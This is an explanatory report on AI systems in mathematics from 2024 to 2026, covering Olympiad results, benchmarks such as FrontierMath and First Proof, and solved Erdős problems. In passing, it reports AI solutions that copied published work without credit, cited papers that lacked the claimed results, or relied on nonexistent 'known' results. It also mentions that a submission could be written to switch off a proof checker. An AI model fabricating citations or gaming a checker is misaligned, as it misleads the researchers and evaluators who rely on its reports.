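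At the 2024 IMO, people translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved completely. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by IMO rules and awarded 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) called this result the first AI performance at silver-medal level.

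The contest allows nine hours for all six problems. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, so they did not match a silver medallist under contest conditions. Still, their proofs for hard new problems were certainly correct, while language models writing in prose could not be trusted at the time to prove such problems correctly.

### Open provers and lemma-based proofs

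AlphaProof was private and needed a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek-Prover, first released in 2024, was an open model trained in a similar way on several million autoformalized statements and the proofs it found for them. Its second version, from April 2025, combined formal proving with reasoning in prose. A large general model split each theorem into smaller claims, and a small prover filled in the proofs, much as in the earlier work on formal sketches. DeepSeek then trained a single model to do both.

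Version 2 of Goedel-Prover, a project led by researchers at Princeton, was trained on artificial problems of gradually increasing difficulty and learned to correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. Its model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better on miniF2F than DeepSeek's with 671 billion, given the same number of attempts.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover changed the unit of work from a whole proof to a lemma. It states lemmas that might help, proves them separately, and keeps every one that Lean accepts, so even a failed attempt can produce lemmas for later ones. For the hardest problems, it writes thousands of conjectures before trying to prove the main result. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, plans a proof in prose, divides it into lemmas, translates these into Lean and searches for their proofs. If it cannot prove some of them, it revises the plan.

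### Five problems out of six in 2025

At the 2025 IMO in July, an advanced version of Google's Gemini with a mode called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Both worked directly from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google also kept to the contest's time limit. The programmer Simon Willison considered this much more impressive than the 2024 result because a single model had finished within the time limit and nobody had translated the problems.

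IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had former medallists grade its own, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the organizers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had been involved. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, said the model was not built for the IMO and used new general methods for tasks whose results are hard to verify. Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems.

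Formal systems reached the same level. Aristotle solved five problems in Lean. Seed-Prover had four complete proofs and part of a fifth by its deadline, for a total of 30 points, and completed the fifth later.

None of these systems solved problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112. Leaving the uncovered squares along a diagonal takes 4,048 tiles, which is easy to mistake for the minimum. Finding the best arrangement and proving it optimal both take a new idea, and small cases are a poor guide. Five human contestants had perfect scores that year.

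Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the result mostly confirmed an ability that public models had shown for months. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had solved one moderately hard problem from the same contest in its best of four attempts. However, *MathArena* (2025) reported that publicly available models scored below 40%, or fewer than 17 points, when a bronze medal took 19. The gap between the companies' private models and everyone else's was large, but it soon closed. By May 2026, a published model called SU-01 scored 21 points on the same problems in a single pass and 35 with more computing time per problem.

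The December 2025 Putnam competition tested both approaches on undergraduate problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its prover solved all 12 problems in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a DeepSeek system writing in prose scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. The Putnam's graders marked its proofs, knowing that a language model had written them.

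### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 both scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO in Shanghai. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions. Chen (2026) noted in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of a planned family of three models.

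| IMO | System | Points | Time | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | up to three days per problem | two mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | contest time | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | contest time | former medallists |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | deadline set for companies | IMO organizers |
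| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | deadline set for companies | IMO organizers |

Other models could do it too. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores in an informal test for four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot AI. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested five models on the 2026 problems, which came out after the models' training had ended. The graders gave seven points for a complete proof and none for a proof with an important gap. A different model checked each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the checks. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems.

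The other models failed on problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. It was also hard for people. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* shows that only two of the six members of the second-placed US team solved it completely. The software around a model also affected its score. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points with its developer's coding agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn, a program that manages a model's work over many attempts.

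In 2026, an IMO gold medal required 29 points, which an AI model could by then score very cheaply. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a test in which the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost.

### What contests leave out

Everyone who attempts an Olympiad problem knows that it has a solution and that a very good teenager can find it in a few hours. A contestant who is stuck can therefore rule out any approach that would take 50 pages or a theorem from graduate school. A mathematician working on an open question does not know whether the statement is true or whether current methods can settle it. For example, the first conjecture about knots that Davies and colleagues made with the help of a neural network was false, even though plenty of data supported it.

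Contest proofs are also short, usually a few pages, whereas the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture took 300. An error rate that is tolerable in a short proof can make a long one unreliable. If each page independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, a three-page proof is sound 97% of the time and a 300-page proof about 5%.

The problems are also self-contained. They use school mathematics and supply every definition, so a contestant doesn't need to search the literature or invent a concept. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists other parts of mathematical work that its own tests omit, including making conjectures, explaining ideas clearly and working with a person who asks questions and gives feedback.

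Even so, the 2025 results changed how mathematicians used AI. Quanta Magazine reports that some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone started trying them on their own research questions.

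## Tests of research-level mathematics, 2024–2026

Solutions to contest problems were widely available online, so models might have been trained on them (contamination), and by 2024 the best models could solve most of the easier problems. Because of these weaknesses, test makers first commissioned new problems from specialists. Later they turned to unpublished results from mathematicians' own research and to questions nobody had answered.

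### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Specialists wrote the problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check and that should be too complicated to guess. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The original 300 problems, in Tiers 1–3, range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems.

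One of the few public problems is to find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 for which the solutions of *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) form at least three curves, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients and only odd powers, with first term *x*¹⁹ and last term −19*x*. The answer to submit is *p*(19).

The simplest candidate, *x*¹⁹, fails because its equation breaks up into 19 straight lines (18 of them involving complex numbers). The polynomial that works turns *t* + 1/*t* into *t*¹⁹ + 1/*t*¹⁹. If *x* = *t* + 1/*t* and *y* = *s* + 1/*s*, then *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) exactly when *s*¹⁹ equals *t*¹⁹ or 1/*t*¹⁹, which gives one straight line and nine other curves. Calculating *p*(19) is then easy. Start with 2 and 19, and make each new number 19 times the last one minus the one before, which gives 359, then 6,802, and so on. The twentieth number in the list is the answer:

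1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Nobody will guess a 25-digit number by luck, but a model can still get full marks without a proof, as with Olympiad answers. Here it only has to recognize the right family of polynomials, even though proving that no other polynomial qualifies requires a theorem about permutation groups.

In Epoch's tests, a model can use up to a million tokens per problem to reason and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and scores either one point or zero.

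### OpenAI's funding and access

Epoch did not disclose at first that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. The funding became public in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, where no other model had reached 2%. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu conceded that they should have been told, and explained that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. He said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 a few months later, it scored about 10%, although OpenAI had probably allowed the version it tested more computing time.

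According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch held back the rest, which allows a rough test of whether access helped. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI did not have. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and five of them were among those 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

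So leaked solutions probably don't explain much of the progress. The comparison is weaker for Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI had seen all of those questions and only some of the answers were secret.

### Rising scores and faulty problems

Every model scored below 2% on FrontierMath when it launched in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). Less than two years later, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem in the benchmark's Tier 4 that no AI had solved (henry, 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

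| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best at launch | original | under 2% | |
| July 2025 | Best at Tier 4's launch | original | | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | original | | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | revised | | about 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | revised | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | revised | | 97.6% |

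The June scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4.

The two versions are not comparable, because many of the original problems were wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If each error made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only about 58% on the original benchmark, or 62% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was therefore better than it looked, and some of the jump to Fable 5's 88% came from the corrections.

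The errors may also have skewed forecasts. An October 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that less than 70% were within their reach. Some of the remaining problems were presumably out of reach because their recorded answers were wrong.

In May 2026 Epoch's Greg Burnham argued that anyone making a new reasoning test would have to give up at least one of four things: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading and human experts' superiority over AI. Most of the tests that followed FrontierMath gave up either easy grading or human superiority.

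### First Proof

Mathematicians need proofs more often than numerical answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. They had already proved each answer in five pages or less but had never published the proofs. They put encrypted solutions online and gave anyone about a week to try the questions.

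The rules prohibited mathematical help from people, but the organizers could not enforce this. They did not grade the entries, which participants discussed in an online forum. OpenAI had its model exchange messages with ChatGPT to verify and format its proofs, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. The company admitted that its process was "not as clean as we would like". Quanta Magazine reports that the entries together solved over half the problems, with varying degrees of autonomy. This is good evidence that AI could help prove such results, but much weaker evidence that it could prove them alone.

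In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, for up to 24 hours and without human input. They accepted only public models, alone or inside a harness, software that calls models many times and checks their work. The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and harnesses from three academic teams. One of the harnesses, ProofCouncil, came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University.

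Thirty referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees per solution. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees treated a gap as minor if they would trust an expert to fix it without checking the correction.

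At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. One of the ten shows why experts had to do the grading. In this problem, weights that add up to 1 are each kept independently with probability *p*. The task is to find every *p* for which the kept weights add up to at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. Two equal weights rule out every value between 1/2 and 1, because both have to be kept, which happens with probability only *p*². Three equal weights rule out the values between 1/3 and 1/2.

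The mathematicians who set this question suspected that the inequality holds up to 1/3 but could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to a 40-year-old conjecture. ProofCouncil missed the link but proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is a positive whole number, and for *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. The second result was apparently new. The solution neither matched the official answer nor settled the question completely, so it could not have been graded with an answer key, but all three referees passed it with minor revisions.

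How hard a problem was for humans did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. One system solved a problem about random heat flow that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it.

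The systems did best when a similar proof already existed. Three of them solved a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof. Some solutions copied its labels and parts of its wording without credit. Referees also complained that solutions spelled out routine steps but skipped the hardest ones, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

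Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians, but added that the systems had not matched top mathematicians. That comparison seems unfair, since no mathematician tried all ten problems in 24 hours. The contributors solved only their own problems, taking from a few hours to several months. The organizers had discarded two candidate problems that turned out to follow quickly from existing papers, and the models they tried beforehand had solved none of the final ten. The systems might do better on the ordinary lemmas mathematicians need every day.

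### The third round

First Proof (2026) repeated the test in October with ten new problems, whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. This time, wrong answers lost points, to encourage systems to report failure. Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

| System | Second round, June 2026 | Third round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
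| OpenAI's model with a single prompt | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| Humanize, using the open model Kimi K3 | | 0 of 10, for about $2,000 |

The OpenAI models were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil also switched to newer models, so its improvement doesn't come from the harness alone. Between them, the five systems solved all ten problems. Referees judged Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. This gap was much wider than the roughly four months Epoch had measured on general benchmarks.

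Referees now scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

First Proof also takes money from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the donations are unrestricted and are not used to pay its editors. In the second round, it barred problem contributors from working for AI companies from March to September. The next round, in January 2027, will test open and private models separately.

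### Unsolved problems that a program can check

If a test consists of unsolved problems, its answers can't leak, because nobody has them. Solving one of the problems also produces new mathematics. But it can be hard to tell whether a solution is correct. In January 2026 Epoch released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which includes only problems whose solutions a program can check.

One of them was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are too many grids to try them all, but a program can check a proposed one in moments by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem, and a mathematician confirms a solution before it counts in the main results.

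By the end of July 2026, the set had 50 problems. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher from Anthropic credited Claude and three people with the solution. Epoch also removed three problems from the set, two because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions and one because a counterexample small enough to check might not exist.

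A third kind of removal involved the first problem that AI solved. It came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had classed it as "moderately interesting" and had tried and failed several times to solve it, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch later removed the problem because it decided it was not notable enough. That may well have been right, but reconsidering a problem's importance after an AI has solved it can make progress look slower than it was.

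Epoch has also had trouble deciding how to credit people and AI for solutions. In August it marked an algebra problem as solved by people, partly because one solver said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone.

### Unsolved problems stated in Lean

Most open questions require a general proof rather than a single object. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of such questions stated in Lean. A system can try to prove a statement or its negation, and Lean's kernel can check the proof without a known answer. The collection does not set a time limit, budget or scoring rule, so users have to choose their own.

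*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports an experiment in which a proof-searching system attempted all 353 of the collection's statements of problems posed by Paul Erdős and settled nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. One of the other three concerned the "density" of a set, which mathematicians define in several ways. The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another. It is still open under a third, and a valid proof could not show which definition Erdős had meant.

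Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, selected 68 statements for a stricter test. Each had to be one whose solution a person could publish in a high-level journal. Formal Conjectures supplied 50 of the statements. AI translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed them. Some questions had to be restated. One asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the test includes a separate conjecture for each.

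Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves the exact official statement and adds no assumptions. Comparator also rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, because a submission could be written to switch off the original check.

Adamczewski and Bloom wanted fixed conditions because companies' announcements usually leave out failed attempts, costs and human help. At the September 2026 launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved three more in extra attempts with larger budgets. Each of those three successful attempts cost between $363 and $1,384, which is above the benchmark's limit, so Astra's score of 3% partly reflects the budget. The other 63 problems remained unsolved even though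 all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. None of the models tested so far could have learned these solutions in training. For later models, Epoch can leave out problems solved before a model's training ended, but the remaining set will be smaller and probably harder.

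### Comparing ways of grading

| Method | Example | Main cost | Main source of error | Exposure to contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program compares final answers | FrontierMath | writing problems and answers | faulty answer keys; right answers with bad reasoning | high if private answers leak |
| Experts read proofs | First Proof | 30 referees per round | differences of judgment; overlooked gaps | low, but each round needs new problems |
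| Model reads proofs | some Olympiad tests | computing time | faulty arguments that look convincing | depends on the problems |
| Program checks an object | Epoch's open problems | a separate program for each problem | correct solutions that the program misses | none until someone publishes a solution |
| Proof checker | FrontierMath Erdős | writing the formal proof | a statement that does not match the question | none until someone publishes a solution |

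Model graders would save most of the time experts spend reading proofs if they were reliable. They have become much better at grading Olympiad proofs, and the best now nearly match human graders' total marks. However, a grader can get the total right while giving one proof too many marks and another too few.

Models can make mistakes even when comparing final answers. When two model graders marked answers to about 4,200 competition problems, the choice of grader changed the ranking of the systems. People who examined a sample of the cases where the graders disagreed found that the older grader was wrong in 96.4% of them.

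Research proofs are harder to grade because they usually have no marking scheme and a system's argument may differ from the official solution. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Proof checkers avoid this difficulty but require more work from the system. An OpenAI model's solution to one well-known Erdős problem took 18 pages in prose. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A system with a $300 budget could find such a proof and still score nothing because it could not afford to formalize it.

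## The first open problems solved, 2025 to August 2026

While test makers looked for harder questions, some mathematicians gave AI open problems they already cared about. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried ChatGPT on an optimization problem that had been open for 42 years and that Ryu had failed to solve.

### Nesterov's method

An optimization algorithm searches for the lowest value of a function. Gradient descent, the standard one, takes repeated steps in the steepest downhill direction. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov introduced a faster method in which each step also carries over some of the previous movement. For a smooth convex function (one shaped like a bowl), the height above the minimum after *k* steps is at most proportional to 1/*k*², compared with 1/*k* for gradient descent. But a bowl can have a flat bottom with many lowest points, and nobody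 had proved that Nesterov's method settles at one of them instead of drifting around the bottom forever.

The proof in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) starts with a simplified version, in which a continuous path *X*(*t*) replaces the separate steps. For any lowest point *z*, let

*E*(*z*) = *t*²(*f*(*X*) − *m*) + ½|*tX*′ + 2(*X* − *z*)|²,

where *f* is the function, *m* is its minimum value and *X*′ is the path's velocity. Researchers already knew that *E*(*z*) never increases, so it approaches a limit as time passes. Suppose the path keeps returning towards two lowest points, *a* and *b*. Subtracting *E*(*b*) from *E*(*a*) cancels most of the terms and leaves

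*t h*′ + 2*h*, where *h* = |*X* − *a*|² − |*X* − *b*|².

This difference also approaches a limit, so *h* does too. But if *d* is the distance between *a* and *b*, then *h* is close to −*d*² whenever the path is near *a* and close to *d*² whenever it is near *b*. The limit of *h* must therefore equal both −*d*² and *d*², so *d* is zero and *a* and *b* are the same point.

Ryu and several others had missed the subtraction. ChatGPT, using GPT-5 Pro, came up with this argument after a long exchange in which about 80% of its suggestions were wrong. Ryu checked each answer, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. The simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the original problem took a few more days. Jang and Ryu think they could have done this second part without AI in a day or two. Three days after Ryu announced the simplified result online, another group had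 used it to prove the full one.

It is hard to say how much the model needed Ryu's help. Once the proof was public, James R. Lee found a single prompt that led GPT-5 Pro, on the third try, to produce what Jang and Ryu call a complete and correct proof. The prompt suggested looking at pairs of possible limit points. Jang and Ryu consider this a mild hint, but it comes close to giving away the key step. The proof in the transcript they published also seems to have a gap. It assumes that a certain quantity is bounded below, which holds only if the integral of *t*(*f*(*X*) − *m*) over all time is finite. Elsewhere in the same paper, Jang and Ryu explain that existing methods can't prove this and that it may be false.

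Such gaps are easy to miss. An early version of the paper also used ChatGPT's arguments to derive partial results for a related family of equations. Jang and Ryu later found an error that invalidated these results entirely, and admitted that they had checked them less carefully than the main proof.

### The Erdős problems

Many of the next problems solved came from Thomas Bloom's website, which lists over 1,200 of the problems Paul Erdős posed during his very long career. Some of Erdős's problems are famous, while others were mentioned once and then forgotten. Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explains, so some "open" problems have solutions in papers he hasn't seen. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and people had solved some of them years earlier.

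This use of "open" caused an embarrassing mistake in October 2025. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. Weil's post disappeared, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

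The search deserves more credit than Olson (2025) gave it in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, where he dismissed the result as answers scraped off the internet. An old paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms, and ordinary search engines are bad at finding such matches. But finding a proof is different from inventing one, and the two were easy to confuse. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several more problems on the list. One of these problems, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

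The solution to number 728 was new. The problem is to find how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. This is trivial if *a* = *n* is allowed, because the two expressions are then identical. The solution therefore requires *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by at least a fixed proportion. It shows that *a* + *b* − *n* can still be close to any chosen multiple of log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

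Taking *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k* turns the problem into finding an *m* for which C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). By Kummer's theorem, a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) as many times as there are carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For *m* = 3, C(6, 3) is 20. In base 2 the sum is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries, and 2 divides 20 twice. In base 5 it is 3 + 3 = 11, with one carry, and 5 divides 20 once. The proof needs an *m* that gives many carries in every relevant base, while no small prime divides any of *m* + 1, …, *m* + *k* unusually many times. It counts the values of *m* in a long interval that fail either condition and shows that some of the remaining values satisfy both.

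In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI on its own. Kevin Barreto operated GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which together produced a proof in Lean. Sothanaphan translated the proof into ordinary mathematics, and members of the Erdős Problems website's forum searched for earlier work. The strategy was similar to those in papers by Erdős and Carl Pomerance, and Pomerance soon extended his earlier method to get comparable results. The problem was minor, but the solution doesn't seem to have been in the literature.

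It is hard to judge AI's failure rate from a list of successes. Google DeepMind reported four Erdős problems solved autonomously in December 2025. In the wider search behind one of those results, only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). Terence Tao, a mathematician who helps track AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, described the general pattern to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

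### A Lean agent with a published failure rate

In May 2026 DeepMind published results that included the failures. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, the system that settled nine of the 353 formal Erdős statements, or 2.5%. The basic version works as follows:

1. A person supplies a Lean file that states the theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. Markers show which parts the system may change.
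2. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file. It can add lemmas and leave their proofs as `sorry` for the time being.
3. Lean checks the file, and any error messages go into the next prompt.
4. If a session ends with placeholders left, the model adds notes on what it learned, and a new session continues from there.

The full version also calls AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier prover, to fill individual gaps. Like AlphaEvolve, the system keeps a population of candidates, which in this case are partial proofs. Lean can't be used to judge which of two incomplete proofs is more promising, so a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the results into ratings like those used in chess.

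In Problem 125, *A* is the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* is the set of whole numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, for every large enough *N*. Gaps occur wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest member of *B* below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, and the next possible sum is 243, so every number from 207 to 242 is missing.

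The system's proof repeatedly uses near-coincidences like this to show that the answer is no. In one run, AlphaProof proved all but one of the lemmas that Gemini proposed. Gemini split the remaining lemma into three simpler ones, which AlphaProof then proved.

The model calls for each successful proof cost a few hundred dollars. That figure excludes the 344 failures, each of which could continue for 3,000 sessions. Even if a failure cost no more than a success, the total cost per solved statement would be about 39 times as high.

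The team later tried the basic version on the same nine statements, and it solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on most others. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and the basic version with smaller language models also failed on all of them. Most of the ability therefore apparently came from combining a strong general model with Lean's feedback, although this comparison covers only problems the full version had already solved.

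Many failed attempts had relied on an unproved lemma that restated the theorem in different words. Others relied on "known" results that didn't exist. Neither kind would count as a finished proof in Lean, which may not contain `sorry`.

The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the *Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean, and before attempting each one, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first terms of the sequence. People chose suitable problems, checked that the formal statements were faithful and wrote prose versions of some of the proofs. Their judgment mattered most when a question was unclear. The system solved one problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green for real numbers, but Green had meant complex numbers. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, the team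 stated it in Lean, and the system proved that it was valid.

### The unit distance conjecture

These were mostly minor problems, but the one OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026 was among the best known in combinatorial geometry. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

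Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs more often in the grid. A point in a whole-number grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns those distances into 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs of points at distance 1. Larger grids have distances that occur even more often, and using them makes the number of pairs grow as *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*.

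Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points does much better, meaning that for any fixed *δ* > 0, the number of pairs is less than *n*^(1 + *δ*) once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times *n*^(4/3). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed *δ* > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs.

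The construction represents points as numbers. For example, the grid point (*a*, *b*) becomes *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. In this number system some primes split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Choosing one factor from each of *t* such primes and multiplying the choices together gives 2*ᵗ* points at the same distance from zero. The new construction uses number systems of higher degree *D*, in which each number is described by *D* ordinary coordinates. A prime can then split into as many as *D* factors, which gives many more choices.

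Tao gives a rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). If the *t* primes are each about as large as *T*, there are about 2^(*Dt*/2) choices of factors, and the set needs about *n* = *T*^(*Dt*/2) points. Each point has about 2^(*Dt*/2) neighbours at the chosen distance, so the number of pairs is about

*n* · 2^(*Dt*/2) = *n*^(1 + log 2/log *T*).

Erdős kept *D* at 2 and used more primes. They had to get larger, so *T* grew and the extra term log 2/log *T* shrank towards zero. The model kept the primes fixed and increased *D*, so the extra term doesn't shrink. Researchers using Anthropic's Mythos later found an intermediate construction that needs less number theory:

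| Construction | Primes | Degree | Pairs at distance 1, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | more and larger | fixed | *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) |
| Mythos, 2026 | more and larger | grows | *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*) |
| OpenAI's model, 2026 | fixed | grows | *n*^(1 + *δ*) |

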